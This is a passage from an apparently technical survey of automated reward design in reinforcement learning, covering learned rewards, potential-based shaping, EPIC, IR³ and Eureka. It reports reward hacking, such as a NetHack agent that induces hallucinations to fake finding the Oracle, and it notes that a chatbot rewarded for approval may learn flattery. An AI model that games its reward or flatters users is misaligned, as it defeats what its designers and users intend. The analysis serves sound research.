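Here θ₀ is the random starting policy, 𝒯 is a task drawn from a chosen set, L is the number of steps in the lifetime and r is the task reward. If two learned rewards lead to the same final policy, the one that produces it sooner scores higher. The agent trains only on the learned reward. The reward network is recurrent, so it carries memory from step to step, and its input includes the task rewards received so far. A lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut off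 the meta-gradient after a limited number of updates and trained another network to estimate the rest of the lifetime's score.

The experiments used four grid worlds. In Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes, then moves for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. In Random ABC, three objects have new values in each lifetime. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the reward led the agent to A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third, while discouraging B throughout.

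Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open a box, and the positions are shuffled every episode. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as a hand-designed strategy. In the fourth world, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was earning the most. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster to the swap.

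Zheng and colleagues learned all this from plots of the reward over maps, chosen routes and time, not from the network's weights. They also knew what to look for, because they had built each world around a strategy they understood. Someone who saw only the last episodes before a swap would find a reward that punishes the agent for its most successful behaviour, and might well mistake this for a bug.

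The learned reward also reflects assumptions built into the training tasks. Empty Rooms only has one goal, so the reward stops encouraging exploration once the agent has found it. In a building with a second, more valuable goal, the same reward would presumably keep the agent at the first. F, the total task reward, would be correct in both buildings, so reading it would not reveal the error, which would be in the choice of training worlds.

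Even this F requires choosing a time span. When Zheng and colleagues scored single episodes instead of lifetimes, the learned rewards did worse in the three worlds with objects. An agent sometimes has to try an object that may be bad to learn its value, and a single-episode F includes the loss from trying it but not the benefit in later episodes.

The rewards carried over to different agents. In Random ABC, a reward learned with one kind of agent also trained new agents whose left-right and up-down actions were reversed, and others that could also move diagonally. This worked because the reward depended on where the agent ended up, not on which action took it there. The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, although the search had used a different algorithm. Two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward did poorly when the actions were reversed. These results are more encouraging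 than those of Booth and colleagues, whose reward rankings changed with the learning algorithm. But the transfer results come from one small world, and they show only that the reward was useful to the new agents, not that it was the best one for them.

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, applied a similar idea to a simulated robot arm. They avoided the meta-gradient by treating the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives out, and training it with ordinary reinforcement learning to raise F. New arms had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn to reach a point, close a door or press a button. They succeeded more often with the learned reward than with the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. In a broader test, the learned reward helped much less on kinds of task that were not in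 its training.

However, F in these experiments was the hand-written dense reward. Pappalardo and colleagues observe that such rewards are laborious to write and prone to reward hacking, and they leave learning from only sparse rewards to future work. The main argument for reward search, that F can be simpler than a dense reward, therefore doesn't apply here, and any mistake in the hand-written terms is also a mistake in F. The tests did count completed tasks, which provided a separate check on the result.

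### Learning the update rule instead

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues used meta-gradients to learn the whole update rule, which is the procedure that turns experience into changes in the policy. In the notation of the optimal reward problem, they searched over A but not R.

Oh and colleagues train agents that each produce a policy and some predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. A "meta-network" takes in these predictions and the rewards from the game, and defines the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. The meta-network starts out random, and so does the update rule. Many agents then learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and the meta-gradient adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. The resulting method, DiscoRL, outperformed many algorithms designed by people. A rule learned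 on 57 Atari games also worked in unfamiliar sets of environments, and rules learned on more environments worked better.

The rewards still came from the games. Writing a robust reward for a complicated real-world task remains unsolved, and learning a better update rule does not address that problem. A chatbot that earns reward for users' approval may learn to flatter them, and it might learn this sooner with a more efficient rule.

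DiscoRL also makes the agent's training harder to check. Reading a game's scoring rules checks R, but a learned update rule may favour some behaviour for reasons that are not in R. An expert can at least study the equations of a hand-written rule, whereas Oh and colleagues had to analyse the trained system to find out what its predictions meant. Some were of upcoming large rewards, and others were of how random the policy would soon become.

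### Reading a reward that nobody wrote

A plot shows what a reward pays in the situations someone thought to plot. To say something about the reward as a whole, one can measure how far it is from a reward that people understand. The best-known measure is EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains how it works. The first step removes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Such terms can speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two remaining rewards over possible moves and converts it to a distance:

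$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they rise and fall together exactly and 1 if they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the distance. The best reward that Booth and colleagues found for the Hungry-Thirsty world equals 0.55F − 0.05, so its EPIC distance from F is zero. Yet in the 2009 experiments, rewards of this kind trained better agents than plain F. EPIC compares the behavior that rewards encourage, but it doesn't measure how easily an agent learns from them, which accounts for much of how a reward search selects rewards.

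EPIC is also unreliable as a safety check. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee that a policy that does well on one will do nearly as well on the other. The proof relies on differences in reward that don't affect how policies rank under the world's actual dynamics, and EPIC can't identify those differences.

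Calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible move, so it is practical only in small environments. In larger ones, EPIC has to be estimated from a sample. EPIC also compares rewards for single moves, whereas the lifetime rewards of 2020 depend on the agent's whole history.

A formula that gives nearly the same outputs as the network would be much easier to inspect. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried replacing learned update rules and optimisers with such formulas. These networks raise the same problem as learned rewards, and the researchers rated them, by impression, "almost completely uninterpretable". Their method, symbolic distillation, feeds artificial inputs to the network and uses an evolutionary search to find a formula that matches its outputs.

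For a network with seven inputs, the formulas trained agents about as well as the network did. The method struggled with eight inputs, and with about 20 it returned formulas that were nearly constant. Goldie and colleagues did not try it on recurrent networks, where 20 inputs remembered over 20 steps would make about 400 variables. Even the successful formulas contained many unexplained constants. The Atari reward network of 2018 has 28,224 inputs, one for each pixel of four small grey images, so this kind of simplification looks hopeless for it unless something compresses the inputs first.

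In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from the agent's behaviour instead of its reward. They study language models trained with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and several from the same model before this training. They then train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer, which requires it to give high scores to whatever the earlier training encouraged.

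Beigi and colleagues tested this on five reward models they already had, so they could compare the rebuilt rewards with the real ones. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the rebuilt rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred these models' answers to the original models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

Beigi and colleagues then split the rebuilt reward into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score, like the terms of a hand-written dense reward. In one case, the trained model had learned to pad its answers. They gave their system examples of padded answers and looked for features that made unusually large contributions to the scores. They found 22, including features for restating a point, adding needless caveats and making lists. A score based on these features ranked a padded answer above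 a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple length rule.

*IR³* works from behaviour, so it can reveal what a policy has come to favour even where that differs from the reward it trained on, which reading R cannot do. But it needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so somebody must have noticed the problem already. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unexpected failures. Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour, and the one it finds may not predict what the model will do elsewhere. A designer with a learned reward network could skip reconstructing the reward and split that network into features directly, but would still have to know which features to worry about.

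Designers can also restrict the search to readable rewards from the start. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allows only rewards with few non-zero values, or rewards based on a small decision tree. In one test world, an agent moves along a line, picks up a key and then goes to a goal. A tree can describe the reward in terms of whether the agent is near the key, whether it has the key and whether it is near the goal. Devidze also requires that the best policies under the new reward are still good for the original task, and then looks for the reward that lets the agent learn them fastest.

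This is much safer than an unrestricted search, but it assumes an expert who already knows the best policy and the value of each state. For many tasks, finding these is the problem to be solved. A search without such an expert can still restrict its candidates. Sorg and colleagues did this with their short formula for the acrobot, and more recent systems do it by writing rewards as code. However, the best readable reward may score lower on F than the best neural one. Neural rewards are hard to read, as critics say, but the designer chooses whether to include them among the candidates.

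### Can an outer search build something inscrutable?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. He doubts that the algorithm will come out of a huge automated search as something its programmers can't understand. That would be the result if AGI were developed the way natural selection designed the human brain, a comparison many people make. Byrnes instead compares the human genome to the program code and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run.

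Byrnes argues that the outer search might get too little information to invent an algorithm that people couldn't follow. If it has to train each new design from scratch for weeks or months before scoring it, it will get very few scores in any reasonable time. He thinks those scores might supply only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune some settings of an algorithm that people designed. He contrasts this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, whose training drew on many gigabytes of experience.

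In the comments, a reader cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which had rediscovered a standard learning method, as a counterexample. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen a formula of at most 104 bits, which fitted into perhaps thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers could easily explain the formula. Another reader objected that GPT-3 learns from examples in its prompt, so training had already produced a learning algorithm that nobody designed. Byrnes agreed in a sense, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

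His argument fits the early reward searches well. Choosing one of 3,240 candidates takes fewer than 12 bits, and the result was a table that a patient reader could work through. But the argument doesn't cover a neural reward trained by gradient. In the 2018 Atari experiments, the meta-gradient updated the reward network after every 80 steps of play, or about 625,000 times in a run, and each update could adjust all 1.7 million weights. This is much closer to ordinary neural network training than to the slow search Byrnes describes, which gets a single score at the end of each lifetime. His own example of something inscrutable is a neural network, an image classifier that correctly recognises a fish by multiplying the image's pixels by huge tables of numbers.

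Byrnes was writing about whole learning algorithms, and he expected people to write the reward by hand, starting with something easy and improving it by trial and error. Part of his point still holds for neural rewards. The designers know which network produces the reward, what inputs that network takes and how the agent uses the reward, so they can plot the reward, replace it or switch it off. They could do none of this if a system had developed its own reward somewhere inside a black box.

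DiscoRL weakens another of his arguments, that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. Its update rule is a neural network found by search. But people still chose to include a policy, a set of predictions and an external reward.

The amount of compute that training requires may make the argument about information relevant again. Goldie and colleagues note that meta-learning can take thousands of TPU-months, a TPU being Google's chip for AI. When one full training run takes months, a designer can compare only a few, which is enough to choose among readable rewards but not to shape a large network. A designer who wanted a neural reward would have to rely on meta-gradients from short stretches of training. The resulting reward could be unreadable and never tested on a fully trained agent.

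## Sparse success signals as the outer objective

An unreadable training reward would matter less if its designer knew that it could not change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when this holds for hints added to a simple success reward. Later methods use a search to set how closely an agent should follow such hints. Both the 1999 result and the later methods assume that the success reward is right, which is not true in some tasks.

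### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Carelessly designed intermediate rewards caused trouble early on. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for making progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop because it received the bonus whenever it moved closer and no penalty when it moved away.

Ng and colleagues avoid this by making the agent pay the bonus back. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the same term that the EPIC distance leaves out of account. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

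$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

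This would have fixed the stepping-stone example of Marklund and colleagues, in which a bonus of 2 per step kept the agent on the stone permanently. If the designer gives the stone a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of zero, then, ignoring discounting, arriving at the stone earns −1 + 2 = 1, the same as with the faulty bonus. But staying there earns −1 per step, and moving on to the goal earns 20 − 2 = 18. A full round still earns 19, as it did without the potential.

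Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Why the guarantee does not cover learning speed

The guarantee applies to the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these extra rewards produces exactly the same updates as adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates instead. The potential therefore works as a starting guess, which saves the agent time unless the guess is bad and has to be unlearned.

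*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that the extra rewards leave the average update unchanged for agents that adjust a policy directly. The extra rewards can still make individual updates more or less noisy. The left-or-right agent from the meta-gradient example earns 1 for going right and 0 for going left. When it picks each direction half the time, the update to its weight is the reward times 0.5 after going right and the reward times −0.5 after going left.

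- With no potential, the update is 0.5 after going right and 0 after going left, which averages 0.25.
- With a potential of 0.5 at the start, every reward drops by 0.5. The update is then 0.25 either way, with no noise at all.
- With a potential of 3, the update is −1 after going right and 1.5 after going left. The average is still 0.25, but half of the updates now push the agent the wrong way.

The evidence for faster learning is limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that studies reporting it mostly used grid worlds or other small systems, while most successful work in robotics used ordinary bonuses without the guarantee. The paper also explains that engineers would like the method to work because they could then state the intended behaviour in a simple task reward and use the potential only to help the agent learn. Defenders of reward search want the same division of labour.

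### Learning how far to follow the hints

Gupta and colleagues drop the restriction on the form of the hints and use a search instead. The designer supplies a primary reward, r_p, which measures success and which everyone trusts, and an auxiliary reward, r_aux, which contains hints that may be wrong. The training reward combines them:

$$r_\phi(s,a)=\phi_1(s)+\phi_2(s)\,r_p(s,a)+\phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

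The three weights depend on the state, so the agent can follow a hint in one place and ignore it in another. If φ₃ is zero, the hint has no effect, and if φ₃ is negative, the hint counts against what it recommends. The search solves

$$\max_{\phi,\,g}\; F\big(\theta(\phi,g)\big)-\lambda g,\qquad \theta(\phi,g)=\text{Alg}(r_\phi,g)$$

In the lower level (right), the learning algorithm trains a policy θ on the combined reward, with a discount factor g. The upper level (left) chooses the weights and g. F is the policy's total primary reward, and the constant λ sets the size of a penalty on g.

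The penalty is included because many settings of the weights can lead to equally good policies, including settings that ignore the hints. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 considers rewards roughly a hundred steps ahead, while one with 0.5 considers little beyond the next two. A policy trained with a low g can do well on F only if the training reward shows almost immediately which actions are good. The penalty therefore steers the search towards rewards that give quick and useful feedback. Penalising sparse rewards would not achieve this, since a reward of −1 at every step short of the goal is dense but gives no information about where the goal is.

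It also means the upper level no longer maximises F alone. If λ is too large, the search may accept a slightly worse policy to get a lower discount factor. Gupta and colleagues tried several values of λ, so it is another setting that someone has to choose well.

Improving the weights requires knowing how changing them would change the trained policy. Gupta and colleagues work this out from the fact that a fully trained policy has stopped changing, so its average update is zero, rather than using a meta-gradient through one learning step. After a small change in the weights, the policy has to shift just enough to bring the average update back to zero, and they can calculate the size of that shift without a record of the training run. The calculation is accurate only near the end of training. In the experiments, they updated the policy 15 times between changes to the reward, without restarting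 its training.

### Good hints and bad hints

Two of the tests used standard control problems. In CartPole, the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the top score is 500. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the primary reward is 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise.

For CartPole, Gupta and colleagues first tuned a conventional controller that solves the problem. The helpful hint gives 5 points when the agent does what the controller would do and −1 when it doesn't. The misleading hint reverses the signs. For MountainCar, the helpful hint rewards pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which is a known solution. The other hint rewards speed, which is only loosely related to getting out. The scores below are average primary rewards:

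| Training reward | CartPole, helpful hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, helpful hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum of primary reward and hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned combination is the only one that does well in all four columns. It scores slightly lower than the plain sum with the helpful CartPole hint, but this loss is small compared with the protection it gives against the misleading hint.

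In CartPole, potential-based shaping taught the agent to do the opposite of what the hints recommended. From any step onwards, the shaping terms cancel to leave minus the hint for the action taken at that step. An action that the helpful hint recommends therefore loses 5 points, and the opposite action gains 1. Reversing the misleading hint happens to give the right behaviour. The guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state, so it doesn't apply to these hints, which depend on the agent's action. The speed hint in MountainCar depends only on the state, so the guarantee should apply there, yet the agent never got out of the valley. This fits the proof that shaping leaves the average update unchanged. If the agent hardly ever reaches the top, the primary reward alone teaches it almost nothing, and shaping doesn't add to that on average.

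In one grid world, reaching the goal earned 100 points and ended the episode, and a hint gave 50 points for each entry to the centre, which lay on the way. When the two rewards were added without weights, three visits to the centre were worth more than the goal, and the agent learned to circle there. The search gave the hint a negative weight at the centre, and the agent went to the goal. In another version, the hint pointed the wrong way near the start and the right way near the goal, and the learned weights reversed it only near the start.

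These tests don't include an agent trained on the primary reward alone, so they show that bad hints did little harm but not how much good hints helped. The misleading CartPole hint is also unusually easy to detect because it is wrong in every state. A hint that misleads only in rare situations would affect F less, so the search would have less information for detecting it.

### What the method takes for granted

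The procedure removes errors in the hints if those errors lower the primary reward during training. Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues studied made this kind of error when they added terms to a correct F. The procedure doesn't correct errors in the primary reward, r_p. Gupta and colleagues define a hint as misspecified if the best policy for the sum of r_p and the hint differs from the best policy for r_p alone. This definition assumes r_p is correct, so any conflict between the two counts as an error in the hint.

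Gupta and colleagues ran their largest test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose standard reward has a term for moving forward and a small penalty for using its motors hard. They made forward movement the primary reward and treated the penalty as the hint. When they made the penalty four times larger, agents trained on the plain sum of the two failed to learn, but agents trained with the search still learned to run.

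This is a success as a test of robustness to a badly chosen weight, but someone building a real robot may also care about energy use and worn-out joints. Because the motor penalty is classed as a hint, F contains only forward movement, and the search can weaken the penalty whenever that makes the robot faster. If the hint correctly accounts for something the primary reward omits, the procedure will discard that correction. A designer can avoid this by putting both terms in F, but then has to choose their relative weight by hand, which the search was meant to make unnecessary.

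### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In some tasks, the designers know how the success signal is wrong. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to answer questions about Wikipedia tables by writing short programs. The reward is 1 if the program returns the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In one of their examples, the question is which nation won the most silver medals, and the answer is the USA. A program that finds the highest number in the silver column gets it right. So do programs that find the nation with the most gold medals or pick the top-ranked nation, because the USA leads the table on all three measures. All three programs earn a reward of 1 because the reward depends only on the answer, but the designers want programs that express what was asked, and only the first does.

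Their method, Meta Reward Learning, adds an auxiliary reward that ranks the successful programs:

$$R_\phi(a\mid x)=\phi^{\top}f(a,x)\,R(a\mid x)$$

Here x is the question with its table, a is the program, and R is the original reward of 1 or 0. The list f holds 11 hand-chosen features, such as how many of the question's names and numbers also occur in the program, how well the program's columns match the question, and how long the program is. The weights φ set each feature's importance. A program with the wrong answer still gets zero reward, since R is zero.

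The search sets φ with the help of questions held out from training. Each round has two steps:

1. The agent updates its policy on the training questions, using the auxiliary reward.
2. The search tests the updated policy on held-out questions, using only the original reward, and moves φ in the direction that would have made this score higher.

The second step uses a meta-gradient, as in Zheng and colleagues' work on Atari games, but calculates it on questions that the first step did not use. Suppose each question asks which country won the most silver medals, and in half of all medal tables that country also won the most gold. If the one training table is like this, looking for gold and looking for silver earn the same reward. On ten held-out tables, an agent that has learned to look for silver gets all ten right, while one that has learned to look for gold gets about five. The second step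 will then raise the weight of features that favour the silver program, such as matching the column named in the question.

### How much the learned reward gained

Accuracy on new questions rose from 42.9% to 44.1% on WikiTableQuestions, whose questions often need several steps of reasoning, and from 72.4% to 74.8% on WikiSQL, a larger set with simpler questions. These are averages over five runs, and both results were the best at the time for agents that learned only from answers.

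The learned reward accounts for only part of this. Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the agent looks for successful programs, so that it collects a more varied set before training. This change alone gave 0.4 points on WikiTableQuestions and 1.8 on WikiSQL, which leaves 0.8 and 0.6 points for the learned reward. The learned reward's effect is small, but the features alone don't explain it. When they used the same features to re-rank the programs of an already trained agent, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell by 3 points. When the re-ranking also included how likely the agent was to write each program, accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

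Sample programs illustrate the improvement. Asked for the densest tree in India, the agent without the learned reward looked for the densest tree in the whole table, which gave the right answer only because that tree grows in India. The agent with the learned reward first selected the trees in India. Asked how many languages had at least 20,000 speakers, the first agent counted those with more than 20,000, which gave the right answer only because no language in the table had exactly 20,000. The second agent counted those with at least 20,000.

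However, the published gains were measured by whether answers were right, so an accidental success on a test question counts as much as a deliberate one. WikiSQL includes a correct program for every question, but Agarwal and colleagues left these programs out of their experiments to study learning from answers alone. Comparing the agents' programs with the correct ones would have shown how often a right answer came from the right program.

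A smaller experiment measures the problem more directly. A blind agent has to cross a maze with deadly traps by following written directions, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. Agarwal and colleagues gave it a stock of successful routes to learn from, and deliberately included routes that reach the goal without following the directions. There were 240 training mazes, 60 held-out mazes for tuning the reward and 300 new mazes for the final test. The figures are percentages of mazes solved:

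| Reward | Held-out mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| With auxiliary reward, tuned by trial runs | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| With auxiliary reward, tuned by meta-gradient | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| Correct routes only | 95.7 | 92.6 |

The agent in the last row saw no accidental routes, so its score shows how well an agent does without the flawed signal. On new mazes, the flawed signal lowers the score by about 23 points, and the best auxiliary reward recovered fewer than 5 of them. On the held-out mazes, the same reward recovered 10. Scores on the two sets differ by 8.5 points for the agent trained with that reward, but by about 3 for the other three agents. The search had apparently begun to fit the 60 held-out mazes. Once a search has used a held-out set repeatedly, scores on that set overstate the improvement.

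### What held-out cases add

All four agents solved nearly 100% of their training mazes. A search that scored rewards on those mazes could barely have distinguished between them, because routes scored equally well whether or not they followed the directions. The held-out mazes showed the difference, even with the same rule for success.

The extra cases add new information, so this is more than a change of level. For the table questions, that information is more tables and more answers that people have supplied. One right answer is weak evidence that a program does what the question asks, but right answers across many different tables are much stronger evidence. When F's mistakes are accidents that vary from case to case, new cases expose many of them. Critics who say that a search optimises F's mistakes along with everything else are therefore too pessimistic about mistakes of this kind.

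Testing on new cases doesn't expose a flaw that all the cases share. In another of the samples, the agent without the learned reward had to find the first person to hold a certain title, and it took the first row of the table. This works whenever a table is in date order. If nearly all the tables in the collection were in date order, the held-out questions would support the shortcut, and it would fail only when someone used the agent on tables in a different order. A consistent error in the answers would also go undetected.

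In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) describe the work as a small step towards modelling rewards without any human supervision. People did not have to write model programs, but the search depended on people to write the answers, choose the features and decide which questions to hold out. The learned reward is at least easy to interpret, since the paper reports that its weights favour shorter programs that use more of the names in the question, as one would expect.

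### An Oracle that wasn't there

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes a case where a simple success check was wrong in the same way every time. The case comes from NetHack, a text-based game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. Winning is easy to detect, but so rare that it gives a learning agent no usable signal. It would be little help to a reward search either, since every candidate reward would score zero. Researchers therefore set smaller tasks, such as finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down.

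In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this task. They used a language model to choose the preferred message in pairs of messages from the game, then trained a network to turn these preferences into a reward. The agent received this reward as guidance, plus 50 points for finding the Oracle. It succeeded in about 30% of games according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Earlier methods had made no real progress on the task without human demonstrations.

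The researchers found that the agent never went down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack, this makes the player hallucinate, so the appearance of every monster on the screen keeps changing at random. Eventually, a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle. The success check tested for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent, so the agent received the reward.

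Nobody ran a reward search here, but a search with this success rate as its outer objective F would have ranked the agent far above its predecessors. Testing on held-out games would not have prevented this, because every game already has a new dungeon and the trick works in all of them. A method that learns how far to follow the hints would not have prevented it either, because it would use the flawed check as its trusted primary reward.

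Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. They suspect that their hints made the agent better at exploring, so it reached rarer parts of the game. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition. Their agents played rather like people when trained on the language model's reward alone, staying alive and gaining experience. The unwanted behaviour appeared when the researchers combined that reward with the task reward. A better training reward can thus expose flaws in F that weaker agents never reach.

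Watching the agent play made the problem obvious, but reading the success check alone would not have revealed it, even though the check is about as short as an outer objective can be. A reader would also have had to know that the check relied on what was on the screen, and that eating a certain monster changes the display.

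## Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers searching for reward functions have increasingly used language models to write the training reward as program code. A short program can combine distances, speeds and conditions far more freely than a four-number table, and a person can still follow it, unlike a neural reward. Most programs are useless as rewards, so trying them at random would be hopeless, but language models propose mostly sensible ones.

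### How Eureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It runs a loop with GPT-4 as the programmer:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. It then writes 16 candidate rewards in Python.
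2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A hand-written outer objective, F, scores the trained agents, and the loop keeps the reward whose agent scored highest.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning code, along with statistics from its training run, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, so they could try up to 400 rewards.

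The statistics give the value of F and of every term in the reward at intervals during training. F alone can show that a simulated humanoid runs slowly, but not which term is causing the problem. In one search, the statistics showed that the value of a term for upright posture had barely changed during training. GPT-4 rebalanced it against the term for speed and added a penalty for wasted energy, and the next agent scored 4.37, up from 3.79. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only F, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

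*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of the loop on a button-pressing task for a robot arm. A language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed automatic checks that the code ran and returned valid numbers. After a million steps of training on each, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. The loop kept the best reward, which had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, and the model then revised it.

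Good rewards would have been hard to tell from bad ones without training an agent on each. In other searches, the benchmark's developers tried a stricter check, which tested whether a reward function gave an expert demonstration more reward than random movement. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. They also measured the EPIC distance between the rewards Eureka found and the tasks' own hand-written dense rewards. On the robot-arm tasks the average distance was about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so Eureka's rewards were broadly similar to the hand-written ones. But across the methods they tested, being closer to the hand-written reward did not predict a better score.

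### Who decided what counts as success

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of them. This figure seems to include ties, because they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, a total of 24 of 29, or 83%.

The training settings suited the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the comparison also favoured Eureka, because the results were judged on F, the same measure Eureka had used to pick its rewards. The experts may have included some terms for reasons that F doesn't measure, such as smooth movement, and those terms could only lower their scores.

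In all 29 tasks, F came from the people who built the benchmarks. A few examples show how much these objectives leave out:

| Task | What the description asks for | What F measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Run forward as fast as possible | Distance gained at each step |
| Cabinet | Open the cabinet door | Whether the door's position is above 0.39 |
| Cup | Hold a cup with two hands and swing it | Whether the cup's rotation is within 0.785 of a target |
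| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |

The kettle objective doesn't measure water, so a robot that held the spout beside the bucket without tilting the kettle would get the maximum score. Starting from the experts' reward, which had a success rate of 11%, Eureka found one with a success rate of 91%, but this only means that the spout reached the bucket more often. The experts' reward also measured distances and ignored water, so automation didn't introduce the omission. Anyone who compares the one-line F with the description can see what is missing.

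### What reading the code reveals

Eureka is a counterexample to the critics' objection about legibility, since Ma and colleagues say the human-written rewards were often less interpretable than GPT-4's. GPT-4 gives its variables clear names and explains each term in a comment, though the comments aren't always correct.

In one of the published examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 decided to add a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and wrote code that subtracts this amount from the reward:

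$$\text{penalty}(\omega)=\begin{cases}e^{-10(\omega-5)} & \text{if } \omega>5\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here ω is the object's spinning speed. Just above a speed of 5, the penalty is almost 1. At 5.5 it is 0.007, and at 6 it is 0.00005. The code therefore punishes a narrow band of speeds and lets the object spin much faster for free, which is the opposite of what the comment describes. The agent's score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. F counts successful turns and ignores speed, so it gave the search no reason to reject the mistake. (Each score comes from a single training run, so the improvement may be luck.)

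Another reward for the same hand includes a term meant to keep the fingertips near the object. But the code gives any fingertip more than 0.1 away the maximum of 1, while one at a distance of 0.05 earns about 0.61. A separate penalty for distant fingertips works as intended and may make up for this. The reward scored 1.45 on a scale where agents trained on F alone score 0 and agents trained on the experts' reward score 1. Ma and colleagues include it among rewards that show Eureka discovering principles that may run counter to human intuition. This term looks more like a bug, though their description may be true of the reward as a whole.

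Working through the formulas can catch errors like these, but other problems appear only in the trained behaviour. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want, and in one experiment, on making a humanoid run, they replaced it with a person's typed comments. GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised energy use, overextended joints and falling. The agent learned to move by squat jumping, which a reader of the code would have had no reason to expect. The person asked for running instead, and the next agent alternated its legs but kept its body very low, like a duck. After another revision, the agent hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then dropped its penalty for a low body, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

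Twenty people who had not worked on the project compared videos of the final agent, which was trained with human comments, with videos of the best agent that the search with F had found. A large majority preferred the final agent, although it ran a little slower. F measured only forward movement, so it would have ranked the final agent lower.

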